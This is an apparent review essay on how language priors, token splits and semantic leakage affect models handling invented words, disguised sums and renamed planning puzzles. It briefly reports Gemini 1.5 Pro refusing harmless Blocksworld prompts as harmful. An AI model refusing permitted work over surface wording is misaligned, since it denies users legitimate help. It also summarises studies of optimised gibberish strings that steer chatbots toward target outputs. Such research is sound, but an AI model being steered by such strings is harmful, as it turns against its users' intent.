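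Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUDISTILL*, instead tried to increase the influence of language by training a small vision-language model partly to imitate the text-only model it was built from. Compared with the same training without imitation, this raised the average score on language-heavy tests from 0.471 to 0.524 and lowered the average on documents and other visual tests from 0.592 to 0.461. A stronger language prior may have caused the drop, but the text-only model may also just have been a poor teacher for visual tasks, since it had never learned from images.

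The same thing happens in Chinese. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, asked models to find malformed characters in handwritten Chinese. The models often replaced a malformed character with the nearest valid one, erasing the mistake they were supposed to find.

### Games with invented words

A transcription has one correct answer, so every change a model makes counts as an error. In a referential game, two players can change an invented vocabulary freely, as long as they still understand each other. These changes show which kinds of words a model tends to produce when it doesn't have to write English.

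Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, had two copies of Llama 3 70B play such a game. The 27 possible objects combined three shapes, three colours and three amounts. Each simulation started with random labels of two to four syllables, such as "watopo" and "nomomeme", so similar objects did not have similar names. Each model's prompt listed the labels for 15 objects. In each turn, one model saw a target object and wrote a label for it, and the other had to pick the target from four options. The new label then replaced the old one in the first model's list, along with a note of whether the previous attempt for that object had succeeded.

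Before the game, the researchers tested whether the models had learned the labels, which were simple pseudowords. The models chose the right label 97% of the time when given options, but when they had to write it, they reproduced it exactly only 45% of the time, even though it was in the prompt. If the researchers had scored only written answers, they would have counted this copying failure as a failure to learn. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so newer models may well copy better.

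The players picked the right object about 70% of the time in the first round and 75% later, compared with 25% by chance. The labels also became more systematic. In the most regular vocabulary, "ginu" stood for the second shape, "pepi" for two and "pitite" for three, so "ginupepi" meant two of the second shape. The labels mostly no longer distinguished the three colours, so "ginupepi" was used for all of them. On average, only 62% of the labels for the 27 objects were unique.

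The researchers then passed the languages down through eight generations, with each new pair learning part of the previous pair's vocabulary. The labels became much easier to reproduce after a single generation. They also became longer, and communication did not improve. The share of unique labels fell from 71% to 52%, so the models had made the language easier partly by giving different objects the same name.

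A follow-up, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), compared these model pairs with 15 pairs of people and 15 pairs of one person and one model. The researchers told all the participants that their partner was a person, and 9 of the 15 people paired with a model believed it.

People found the original labels much harder to learn, and reproduced only 10% of them exactly, though they had to work from memory. Once the game began, they quickly replaced most of the labels. Their success rate rose from 52% in the first round to 80% in the fourth, and 84% of their final labels were unique. Their labels were shorter than the models' and more varied in the order of their parts. Some people showed number by repetition, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. Pairs of one person and one model were less successful, at about 66%, but their languages resembled the human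 ones more than the models' in length, variety and number of unique labels. The model seems to have adapted more than the person did.

These languages became more regular, but there is little sign that they moved towards English. The researchers measured repeated parts, word length and consistency, but not resemblance to English, so a slight drift towards it could have gone unnoticed. Still, the published vocabulary consists of syllables like those in the starting labels, and its word order isn't English. "Ginupepi" puts the shape before the number, whereas English speakers say "two circles". The model may have taken this order from the prompt, which listed shape first and amount last.

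English should have less influence here than in the OCR tests, because a prompt containing 15 invented words makes another such word a likely continuation. This also helps explain the duplicates, since a label that appears twice in the list becomes more likely to appear again. The 2025 paper reports that the researchers restricted the starting letters to stop human players from writing English words, which may have limited how much either kind of player borrowed from English.

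### Following rules for a language with no examples

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages in English and asked models to write in them. They gave no examples of the words the models were supposed to write, whereas the games had given plenty. The title refers to the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns from their training text. The researchers argue that if this were true, a model shouldn't be able to follow instructions whose correct results look so unlike that text.

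The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 answers per model for each rule. One set of tests used letter pairs that are rare in English. In the first condition, the models wrote an English story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an English story. In the third, the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed surrounding commentary.

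| Model | English story | English story, pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Listing the pairs in the prompt had a small effect, but the instruction to use them had a very large one. Llama, tested without post-training, hardly used the pairs in any condition. Its share in the new language was 0.04%, too low to distinguish from its share when the prompt only listed the pairs.

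In a second test, the models had to add an irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" beside each main verb. English speakers rarely put two unrelated verbs together, and the models tended to choose related ones. When the instructions stressed that the added verb should be unrelated to the main verb, all five model versions chose less similar verbs but marked fewer of them correctly.

In the hardest tests, models had to translate between two invented systems. In one test, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending changes the meaning. A correct answer had to satisfy about 15 such requirements. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. Another version replaced letters with digits and punctuation, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Answers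 were scored by how closely their short character sequences matched those in the answer key, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same sequences). Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, followed by GPT-4o with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama with 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues used the number of characters per token to estimate how far the correct answers were from ordinary text. Rare strings split into more tokens, so a lower number indicates more unusual spelling. By this measure, the digit-and-punctuation translation was the least like ordinary text, followed by the story in rare letter pairs and the translation with letters. The double-verb texts came next, and the English stories were the most ordinary.

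The models' scores fell into nearly the same order. The two translations and the rare-pair story were the hardest, the double verbs were easier, and scores on the English stories were almost perfect. The rare-pair story has only one main rule, yet the models scored lower on it than on the double-verb tasks, which have two or three. This suggests that unfamiliar spelling can matter more than the number of rules.

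That comparison needs some caution, because the researchers calculated the token measure from one edited sample answer per rule and scored the rules in different ways. The rare-pair score also counts pairs that straddle two building blocks. If a model correctly joins "qw" and "jx", the score includes "wj", which may not be on the list, so a perfect story could score well below 100%. The extra tokens alone could also cause more mistakes, even without any preference for English.

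Still, the results show that a clear instruction can override the preference for familiar text and make very strange output likely, at least in models with post-training. The preference makes text harder to produce the less familiar it looks, but written reasoning can reduce this difficulty.

### Output from nearly empty input

Liang and colleagues printed more and more of a story on a single image until DeepSeek-OCR could no longer read it. With 2,500 tokens of text, the model's Base mode copied the opening almost perfectly. With 3,000, it began with an unrelated sentence about the growth of the internet. At 3,500 it repeated "The first time in the past", and at 8,000 it wrote "The following text is a placeholder for an image". Beyond 8,500 it produced only HTML code for table cells.

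By that point, the image gave the model hardly any evidence, so the prior determined nearly all of the output. Besides fluent prose, the prior produced loops and web code, both of which Karamolegkou and colleagues saw occasionally in other vision-language models and never in the traditional programs. The fluent sentence about a placeholder also suits a task involving images, so the context probably had some influence even here.

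These outputs are errors because the page contained a story to copy. A prompt consisting only of a full stop has no correct answer. If a model responds with an English paragraph, a maths problem or a piece of code, the response shows what it writes by default but isn't an error. To show an error, a tester has to ask for a particular output and get the default instead, as happened when DeepSeek-OCR turned "ayreadl" into "already".

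## How a label meant to be empty still carries meaning

A model has to read a label before it can copy it. In a puzzle about "flixating" and "chondering" objects, the meaning of those words should come only from the stated rules. But their letters may also resemble other words, and a label like "attack" already has its own meaning.

### A made-up word in pieces

A model has no entry for a word absent from its training data, only for the tokens that the word splits into. Each token has a long list of numbers, learned in training, and tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. The model's layers then combine the numbers of neighbouring tokens. In training, they learned what "att" followed by "ack" means, but a pseudoword gives them only tokens whose numbers were learned from other words.

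Some pseudowords split into more suggestive pieces than others, as Chen, Loca and colleagues show with Italian examples in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026). GPT-4o's software cuts "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian ending that means "little", as in "casetta", a small house. It cuts "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which suggests much to an Italian reader. Splitting a word can also hide a clue to its meaning. Many English words that begin with "gl" have to do with light. The software keeps those letters together in "glitter", which becomes "gl" and "itter", but it splits "glisten" into "g" and "listen".

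A token can have associations even if linguists wouldn't count it as a part of a word. Chen and colleagues cite research by David Haslett and Zhenguang Cai, who found that words sharing a token are closer in meaning than words sharing an equally long run of letters. Haslett also found that models overrate the similarity of the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone", which begin with the same token. But models rate the French verb forms "entrons" and "portons" as dissimilar, because the tokenizer puts the shared ending "-ons" inside a longer token, "rons".

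A label's associations therefore depend partly on how it is split into tokens, which a person can't see by looking at it. A filter that looks for real words in the spelling, like the one Klein-Seetharaman's group uses, will miss some of these associations.

### Whether pseudowords mean anything to a model

*Signal in Noise* (Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues, 2022) tested CharacterBERT, a small model that reads letters instead of tokens, on 40,000 common English words, 20,000 pseudowords and 40,000 random strings. It placed the model's internal representations on a scale from 0 to 1 that separated real words from random strings. The median was 0.75 for real words, 0.50 for pseudowords and 0.17 for random strings. Random strings ending in "s" were closer to real words than most other random strings, perhaps because so many English words end in "s".

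This shows that CharacterBERT is sensitive to how much a string looks like a word. A string can look like a word without carrying meaning, since a reader can tell that "flought" might be English without knowing what it would mean.

A made-up word can suggest a meaning through its sound. Most people match "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a rounded one, an example of sound symbolism. In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) built 2,930 two-syllable pseudowords and asked four models to choose between opposites such as "sharp" and "round" for each word. The models received the words as ordinary text, as phonetic symbols and as audio. The expected answers came from earlier research in which people rated speech sounds.

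The models' average score beat the baseline on 13 of 19 scales. Random guessing would do so on roughly half, so this is only modest evidence, but the models did notably well on "sharp" against "round". Their pattern of scores across the scales also partly resembled people's. The highest correlation was 0.58, for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, and larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people less closely. Jeong and colleagues had left out combinations of word and scale that people's ratings suggested were neutral, so their pseudowords were probably more suggestive than an average label.

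Chen, Loca and colleagues found much weaker effects. They repeated two experiments in which Italian speakers had chosen which of two options was closer in meaning to a given word. In the first, the given word was real and the options were pseudowords. For example, participants chose whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). The second reversed this, giving a pseudoword and two real words as options. Each experiment had 50 questions and 60 human participants.

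For comparison, the researchers used fastText, a much simpler program that represents a string by all its overlapping runs of letters. The table shows how often each system agreed with an individual participant. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | Choosing between pseudowords | Choosing between real words |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 50–54% | 56–60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52–54% | 56–59% |
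| DeepSeek-R1 | 49–53% | 56–58% |
| o4-mini | 54–56% | 58–59% |
| Minerva-7B | 55–59% | 44–51% |

The ranges cover two versions of the instructions. With pseudowords as options, only Minerva was reliably above chance, and only with one version. People disagreed so often that a program always giving the majority's answer would have matched individual participants at most about 71% of the time. fastText came fairly close to that limit, while the language models stayed near chance.

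The models' answers were also inconsistent when questions were repeated. Each model answered every question three times. o4-mini gave the same answer all three times on only 16% to 32% of the questions, depending on the test, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The other models ranged from 32% to 60%. If the pseudowords had strong associations for these models, even ones that people don't share, their answers should have been more consistent.

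These results are less contradictory than they look. Jeong's group told the models which quality to judge, and used audio and spaced-out phonetic symbols to convey the sounds without the usual tokens. Chen's group left the models to find a resemblance in ordinary text, where splitting words into tokens can hide it. The language matters too, because Minerva was the only model trained mainly on Italian, and a test in English might have produced stronger agreement. Pseudowords probably have associations for a model, but only weak ones unless the prompt draws attention to the words' form. To judge how this affects a puzzle, we also need to know whether the associations change a model's answers when they are irrelevant.

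### Semantic leakage

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) tested this with real words in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When a prompt said that a man liked yellow and asked for his job, GPT-4o answered that he was a school bus driver. It said that the favourite food of a man who liked koalas was eucalyptus leaves. The researchers call this semantic leakage. Words can even leak a meaning they don't have in the sentence. After a prompt in which a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle.

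They wrote 109 test prompts, each containing an irrelevant concept such as koalas, and paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out. A separate program then measured how similar each output was in meaning to the concept:

score = 1 if the test output is closer to the concept than the control output is; 0 if it is further away; 0.5 if they are equally close

The Leak-Rate is the average score, written as a percentage. A model with no leakage should get about 50%, because chance alone would make the test output closer half the time. The researchers collected ten outputs per prompt at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. The table shows the results for all 13 models using BERTScore, one of the three similarity programs.

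| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 74.3% |
| GPT-4 | – | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 76.9% |

The other two programs gave 61% to 72% and 73% to 86%. A Leak-Rate of 75% can mean that only half of the outputs leaked. If the other half were closer to the concept or further away by chance, they would add another 25%. The score also counts a tiny difference in similarity the same as an obvious leak. But human judgements also showed leakage, with a rate of 67% for the tuned Llama 3 70B, somewhat below the 71% to 77% from the programs. GPT-4o's rates were similar in Chinese and Hebrew, so the leakage isn't peculiar to English.

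Tuning increased leakage in all five Llama models, although the difference for Llama 2 13B was too small to be reliable. Gonen and colleagues suggest that an answer like "eucalyptus leaves" seems more specific and informative than "pizza", and that tuning may reward such answers.

Some of this may not be a mistake. Writers seldom mention koalas for no reason, and one who mentions them just before a favourite food may well be setting up a joke. A model trained to continue human text would learn to predict the connection.

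Another possibility is that the model builds up a picture of one person and exaggerates it. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this with prompts that said Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food. All nine models (eight small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still had Leak-Rates above 50%, and four leaked more than when the prompt named only one person. The result can't be explained by a picture of Michael, but it could still be explained by a general expectation that neighbouring sentences are connected.

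A word can also influence an answer through gender stereotypes, merely by being in the prompt. When a prompt mentioned that someone had walked past something stereotypically feminine, such as a cosmetics store, the models called that person female 35% of the time, compared with 14% when the person was just walking down the street.

### How much room a word has to leak

These were short, open-ended prompts. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) compared tasks that leave a model more or less freedom, using newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to reveal or hint at the word, and asked for a story. The same model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret word.

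The secret word never appeared in a story, but with "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When Opus read pairs of its own stories, it picked the right one 78% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick scored 79%. GPT-5.4 scored 42%, which is reliably below chance, so its secrets also affected its stories, though in a way that misled the reader. When they weren't told to keep the word secret, four of the five main models scored between 97% and 100%.

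Short jokes leaked no information about the secrets. Opus told the same joke about scientists and atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Five-paragraph essays leaked information only when Llama wrote them.

The earlier account of a prior and a fit helps explain the difference. Thousands of stories suit the instruction about equally well, so a slight association with light or the sea can determine which one the model writes. A stock joke is so much more probable than any other that the association makes no difference. In a planning puzzle, a model that has worked out the next action should likewise be hard to distract. If it is unsure, several actions may seem about equally good, and the everyday meaning of "attack" could affect which one it picks. If so, misleading labels would cause the most errors on puzzles that a model already finds hard, and those errors would be difficult to distinguish from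 the results of weak planning. A model whose working runs to thousands of tokens could also invent a story around the labels, even when they are pseudowords.

Larger models can leak more. In the secret-word test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) also found that leakage tended to rise with size among small Qwen2.5 models, though not steadily. One likely reason is that larger models make more use of everything in the prompt, including irrelevant words.

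A word may still influence a model that has been told to ignore it. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid anything associated with the secret, most wrote conspicuously about something else. With "patience" as the secret, Opus described a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at over 90 miles an hour. Readers picked the wrong story so often that reversing their answers recovered most of the signal. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept stopped using the word, but their text stayed closer to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) studied how irrelevant emotional wording changes the tone of a model's answer. It found that targeted instructions could reduce the effect. A note saying the labels mean nothing may therefore help, but a tester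 can't assume it removes their influence.

### Sums disguised as sentences

Addition has a correct answer, so leakage can cause measurable errors there, unlike in stories. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits and the signs "+" and "=" with new symbols, listed what each symbol stood for, and asked four models to do the sum. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, and so on, so "34825 + 6071 =" became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer was 40896, which the model could give in ordinary digits or in the new symbols.

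The researchers used the same five sums with five kinds of symbols and ran each prompt ten times, so every figure below is the share of correct answers out of 50.

| What the symbols looked like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
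| A question with a short answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o always recognised the task as a sum, but it got the sum wrong more often as the symbols became more meaningful. The arithmetic was the same throughout, so something about the wording must have caused the decline. Part of the decline may have come from the phrase "answer in one word" in some of the questions, rather than from leakage, because the phrase may have led GPT-4o to skip the written working that helps with long sums. This can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy had already fallen to 82% with plain statements.

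Random strings were the easiest symbols here, although they are the hardest to copy. This makes sense, since a model could translate them into digits at the start and never write them again. A planning puzzle usually requires the model to write its plan in the disguised vocabulary, so the same strings could hurt performance much more there.

The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are identical in four of the five rows. Such a close match between two unrelated models could be a coincidence, but it is unlikely enough to suggest a mistake in the reported data. The paper's statistical appendix also describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as having the same results with unrelated words, but its main results give 90% and 100%.

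The results of De Leeuw and colleagues don't support their general conclusion that language models "do not possess genuine reasoning capacities". If misleading words exposed an inability shared by all language models, o1 should have failed too, but it made only 3 mistakes in 250 answers. A model could also have the ability and still make mistakes because irrelevant meanings interfere. People are slower to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue, even though they can recognise colours. The experiment does show that a model's score on a simple task can depend heavily on the words used to disguise the task, and that models differ greatly in how much this affects them. Misleading names in computer programs pose a similar problem.

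The paper also suggests that written reasoning may make matters worse, because only the two reasoning models ever answered the disguised question itself. For the questions with short answers, this happened in 3 of o1's 50 attempts and 5 of R1's. But o1 was the most accurate model overall, and DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote out its working, came second. The low scorers were one reasoning model and one ordinary model, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

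### Gibberish that steers a model

The strongest effects so far have come from real words, but strings that look like nonsense to people can also have large, specific effects on a model. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, studied such strings in two small models that had to recall facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. In the larger model, prompts written by people produced the right answer 29% of the time, and nonsensical strings found by a computer search produced it 46% of the time. The strings had far higher perplexity than the human prompts. They also activated largely different internal units, so the model seems to have recalled the same facts in a different way.

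Some of these strings look meaningless but contain relevant words or parts of words. One that worked for the question about continents included "Antarctica". In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) examined gibberish that made chatbots of the time write a particular sentence. When the sentence came from Wikipedia, the gibberish often contained pieces such as "wiki", even though the sentence did not. Effective strings also differed from random ones in their statistics and in the internal states they produced. Removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of them from working.

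The model's preference for likely text affected even these specially chosen strings. They succeeded for 13% to 71% of ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and emails, depending on the model and the source, but for less than 3% of random target strings.

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) mostly studied readable instructions that have nothing to do with the task. They selected the most effective ones for four models and tested them on new questions. Across seven benchmarks, the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered an average of 73% of questions correctly with an irrelevant instruction and 60% with the best standard prompt. The two smallest models did no better with irrelevant instructions than with the best standard prompt.

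The researchers also tried gibberish prompts, which kept just enough English to specify the format of the answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with gibberish and 41% with the best standard prompt. But gibberish was worse at making the model choose option A. It worked only 57% of the time, while readable instructions on the theme of coming first worked almost every time. The readable instructions seem to work through semantic leakage, since "first" is associated with the first option, and gibberish has no such theme.

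Some of the gains in accuracy may come from the format of the answers. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, scored 14% on school maths problems when given an instruction selected for a medical multiple-choice test, compared with 90% when given one selected for the maths problems. The medical instruction probably led OLMo to answer with a letter when the question required a number. If so, irrelevant instructions could also raise a score by making answers easier for the marking software to read, without improving the reasoning.

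Nonsense can steer a language model because the model has no separate step that checks whether text makes sense before using it. Every token changes the numbers from which the model computes its next token, and training on human text does little to determine what an unfamiliar combination of tokens will do. Some of the enormous number of possible strings will happen to push the output in a particular direction.

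But the strings in these studies were selected for their effects, often from many candidates. A researcher who invents "xavirm" for a puzzle doesn't select it that way, so the word probably has much less influence. Its influence is also hard to predict, because instructions that Batorski's group found for one model generally worked poorly on others. A label that seems harmless with one model could still interfere with another.

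## Planning puzzles with disguised names

Disguised labels in a planning puzzle can cause trouble both when a model reads the rules and when it writes the plan. The best-known puzzle of this kind is Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues included in PlanBench in 2022.

### The early collapse

In their 2023 follow-up, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With the rules in plain English and no worked example, GPT-4 solved 210. It solved one when misleading dictionary words replaced the ordinary names, and none when random strings replaced them. Adding a worked example raised those two scores to 26 and 12. The researchers concluded that any planning success the models had was "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning".

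Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planning program that starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. With ordinary names, LPG needed about 9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 16 when it started from an empty one. With misleading names, starting from GPT-4's plan saved no steps over an empty one, although it was still better than starting from a random plan, which took 20. In the other experiment, a checking program reported the errors in GPT-4's plan up to 15 times. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of 50 ordinary puzzles that it had failed at first, but only 5 of 50 disguised ones.

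These results show that GPT-4 depended heavily on the names, but they are weaker evidence about why. Copying errors can't explain much of the drop in score with dictionary words, because models copy those easily. GPT-4 may have been unable to plan from rules at all, or it may have had some ability that words like "feast" and "succumb" disrupted. A score of 1 out of 600 is compatible with both explanations. The study's human results don't help decide between them, because the 50 participants, 39 of whom found a valid plan, saw only ordinary names.

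In another version of the prompt, GPT-4 had to list the state of the blocks before each action and explain why the action was allowed, as the worked example did. It then solved 54 of the 600 puzzles with misleading names instead of 26, which hints that these steps had been missing from its earlier attempts. The researchers describe the change in score as no significant improvement, but a doubling over 600 puzzles is unlikely to be chance.

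### What changed with reasoning models

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported results on the same 600 problems for ten ordinary models and OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The table shows some of the scores from prompts that had no worked example.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
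| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% | – |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

No ordinary model reached 5% on puzzles with misleading words, even when given a worked example. Compared with Llama, o1-mini was slightly worse at ordinary puzzles but solved 23 times as many disguised ones, so its advantage can't have come from being better at Blocksworld in general. Something about its training or its long reasoning helped it cope with unfamiliar names. The researchers, who had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, now called o1 an approximate reasoner.

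The random-string version guarded against contamination. o1-preview still scored 37% on it, so the model did not depend on having memorised the misleading words. The drop from 53% to 37% is harder to interpret, because the random-string puzzles also used a formal planning language instead of English sentences. o1-preview also took longer on them, averaging 111 seconds, compared with 40 for ordinary names. In a related test, it wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable random-string puzzles impossible, a mistake it never made with ordinary names.

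Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts on the grounds that a response would be harmful. Misleading words like "attack" and "pain" probably triggered the refusal, since a puzzle about stacking objects contains little else that could seem harmful. The researchers left that score blank, but an automatic test that counted refusals as wrong answers would have mistakenly recorded an inability to plan.

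The researchers also told GPT-4 what each disguised word stood for. If GPT-4 could translate the puzzle and then plan, its score should have approached the 35% it achieved with ordinary names, but it rose to only 10%. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 couldn't combine translating and planning, though it could do each at least some of the time.

Ordinary models could do better when they checked their work. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) asked models from October 2024 to go through their plans action by action, test each condition and revise the plan if they found a mistake. On PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 89.3% without any outside checker. So low scores in the earlier tests partly reflected how little working the model did before it answered.

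### Larger puzzles and newer models

The PlanBench problems need at most 16 actions. In the latest version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues used much harder ones. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of puzzle from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than 1,000 actions. The other puzzles include Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid), Miconic (running a lift) and Transport (delivering packages).

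Each model received its task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other puzzles and a list of common pitfalls. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
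| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

For comparison, Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, solved 234 tasks with either set of names. It had half an hour per task on modest hardware. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu with ordinary names and nearly as many with random strings.

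GPT-4.1 shows the old pattern of solving some ordinary tasks but no renamed ones. GPT-5 solved 152 renamed tasks, which Corrêa and colleagues attribute to its training for problems that require reasoning. But planning ability alone doesn't determine how much a model loses when the names change. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same number of ordinary tasks, yet R1 lost more than three times as many after renaming. A tester who used only random strings would conclude that Gemini was a much better planner, a difference that would barely appear in a test with only ordinary names.

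Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks is small enough that chance could explain a good part of it. With random strings instead of ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks. Random strings are unlikely to have made those puzzles easier, so differences of a few tasks probably mean little.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues interpret this as extra effort to make up for the missing meaning, though some of the extra length may be because random strings take more tokens to write. A token limit is therefore stricter for renamed puzzles, and the model may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

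### Recognising a puzzle without its names

Google's interface shows some of Gemini's reasoning, so the researchers could look for signs that it had identified the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight from their rules alone, and never identified the other four. For example, it identified Sokoban from a set of random strings describing a grid and objects to push.

| Puzzle | Recognised when renamed | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
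|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 |

Recalling familiar puzzles can't explain most of the model's success with random strings. It lost seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the puzzle and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. If its success had come mainly from recall, it should have lost much more in the second group. This conclusion assumes that the model's written reasoning shows when it recognises a puzzle, which is uncertain because a model could use a familiar strategy without naming the puzzle.

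Recognition seems to have mattered much more for QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that Kharlapenko and colleagues studied. They gave it 300 four-block puzzles in 20 disguised vocabularies, one of them made of random strings. QwQ solved 65% of the puzzles with random strings, more than with any other vocabulary. It often explicitly identified the task as Blocksworld, translated the strings into the standard actions, and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that some disguised version of Blocksworld was in its training data. They saw no such recognition in the other vocabularies they examined, and left the random strings out of their later analysis.

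These cases show that a renamed puzzle is content-free only in a limited sense. A model that recognises Blocksworld can recall a method that always works, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. It then only has to carry out that method instead of finding a plan. Gemini often used this method in the ordinary version of the puzzle.

A model may solve a disguised puzzle by recognising it from its rules or by working out a solution from scratch, and its score doesn't show which. Blocksworld is a particularly poor choice for telling these apart because researchers have published so many disguised versions of it. Childsnack or Spanner would be better, at least until disguised versions of those become common too.

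### Renaming a few names at a time

Most studies compare puzzles that keep all their ordinary names with puzzles that keep none. In an experiment published in October 2026, Debnath and colleagues instead replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the action and relation names in 40 Blocksworld puzzles with meaningless ones, keeping the puzzles and their shortest solutions the same. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, which isn't a reasoning model, but prompted it to think through each step. The 95% intervals show the range of true success rates compatible with a sample of 40 puzzles.

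| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26–55% |

The number of valid plans fell from 27 to 16. This drop is probably real, but 40 puzzles are too few to show whether success declines steadily or falls mostly in the middle of the range. The final rise from 37.5% to 40% is a difference of one puzzle.

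Qwen never refused to answer, so all the failures were faulty plans. The increase in failures consisted of malformed actions, such as a line with a name that wasn't in the renamed puzzle, and inapplicable actions, such as picking up a block with another on top of it. A malformed action suggests that the model had trouble writing the labels, while an inapplicable one suggests that it lost track of the blocks or misread a rule. Debnath and colleagues report the two kinds together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from each.

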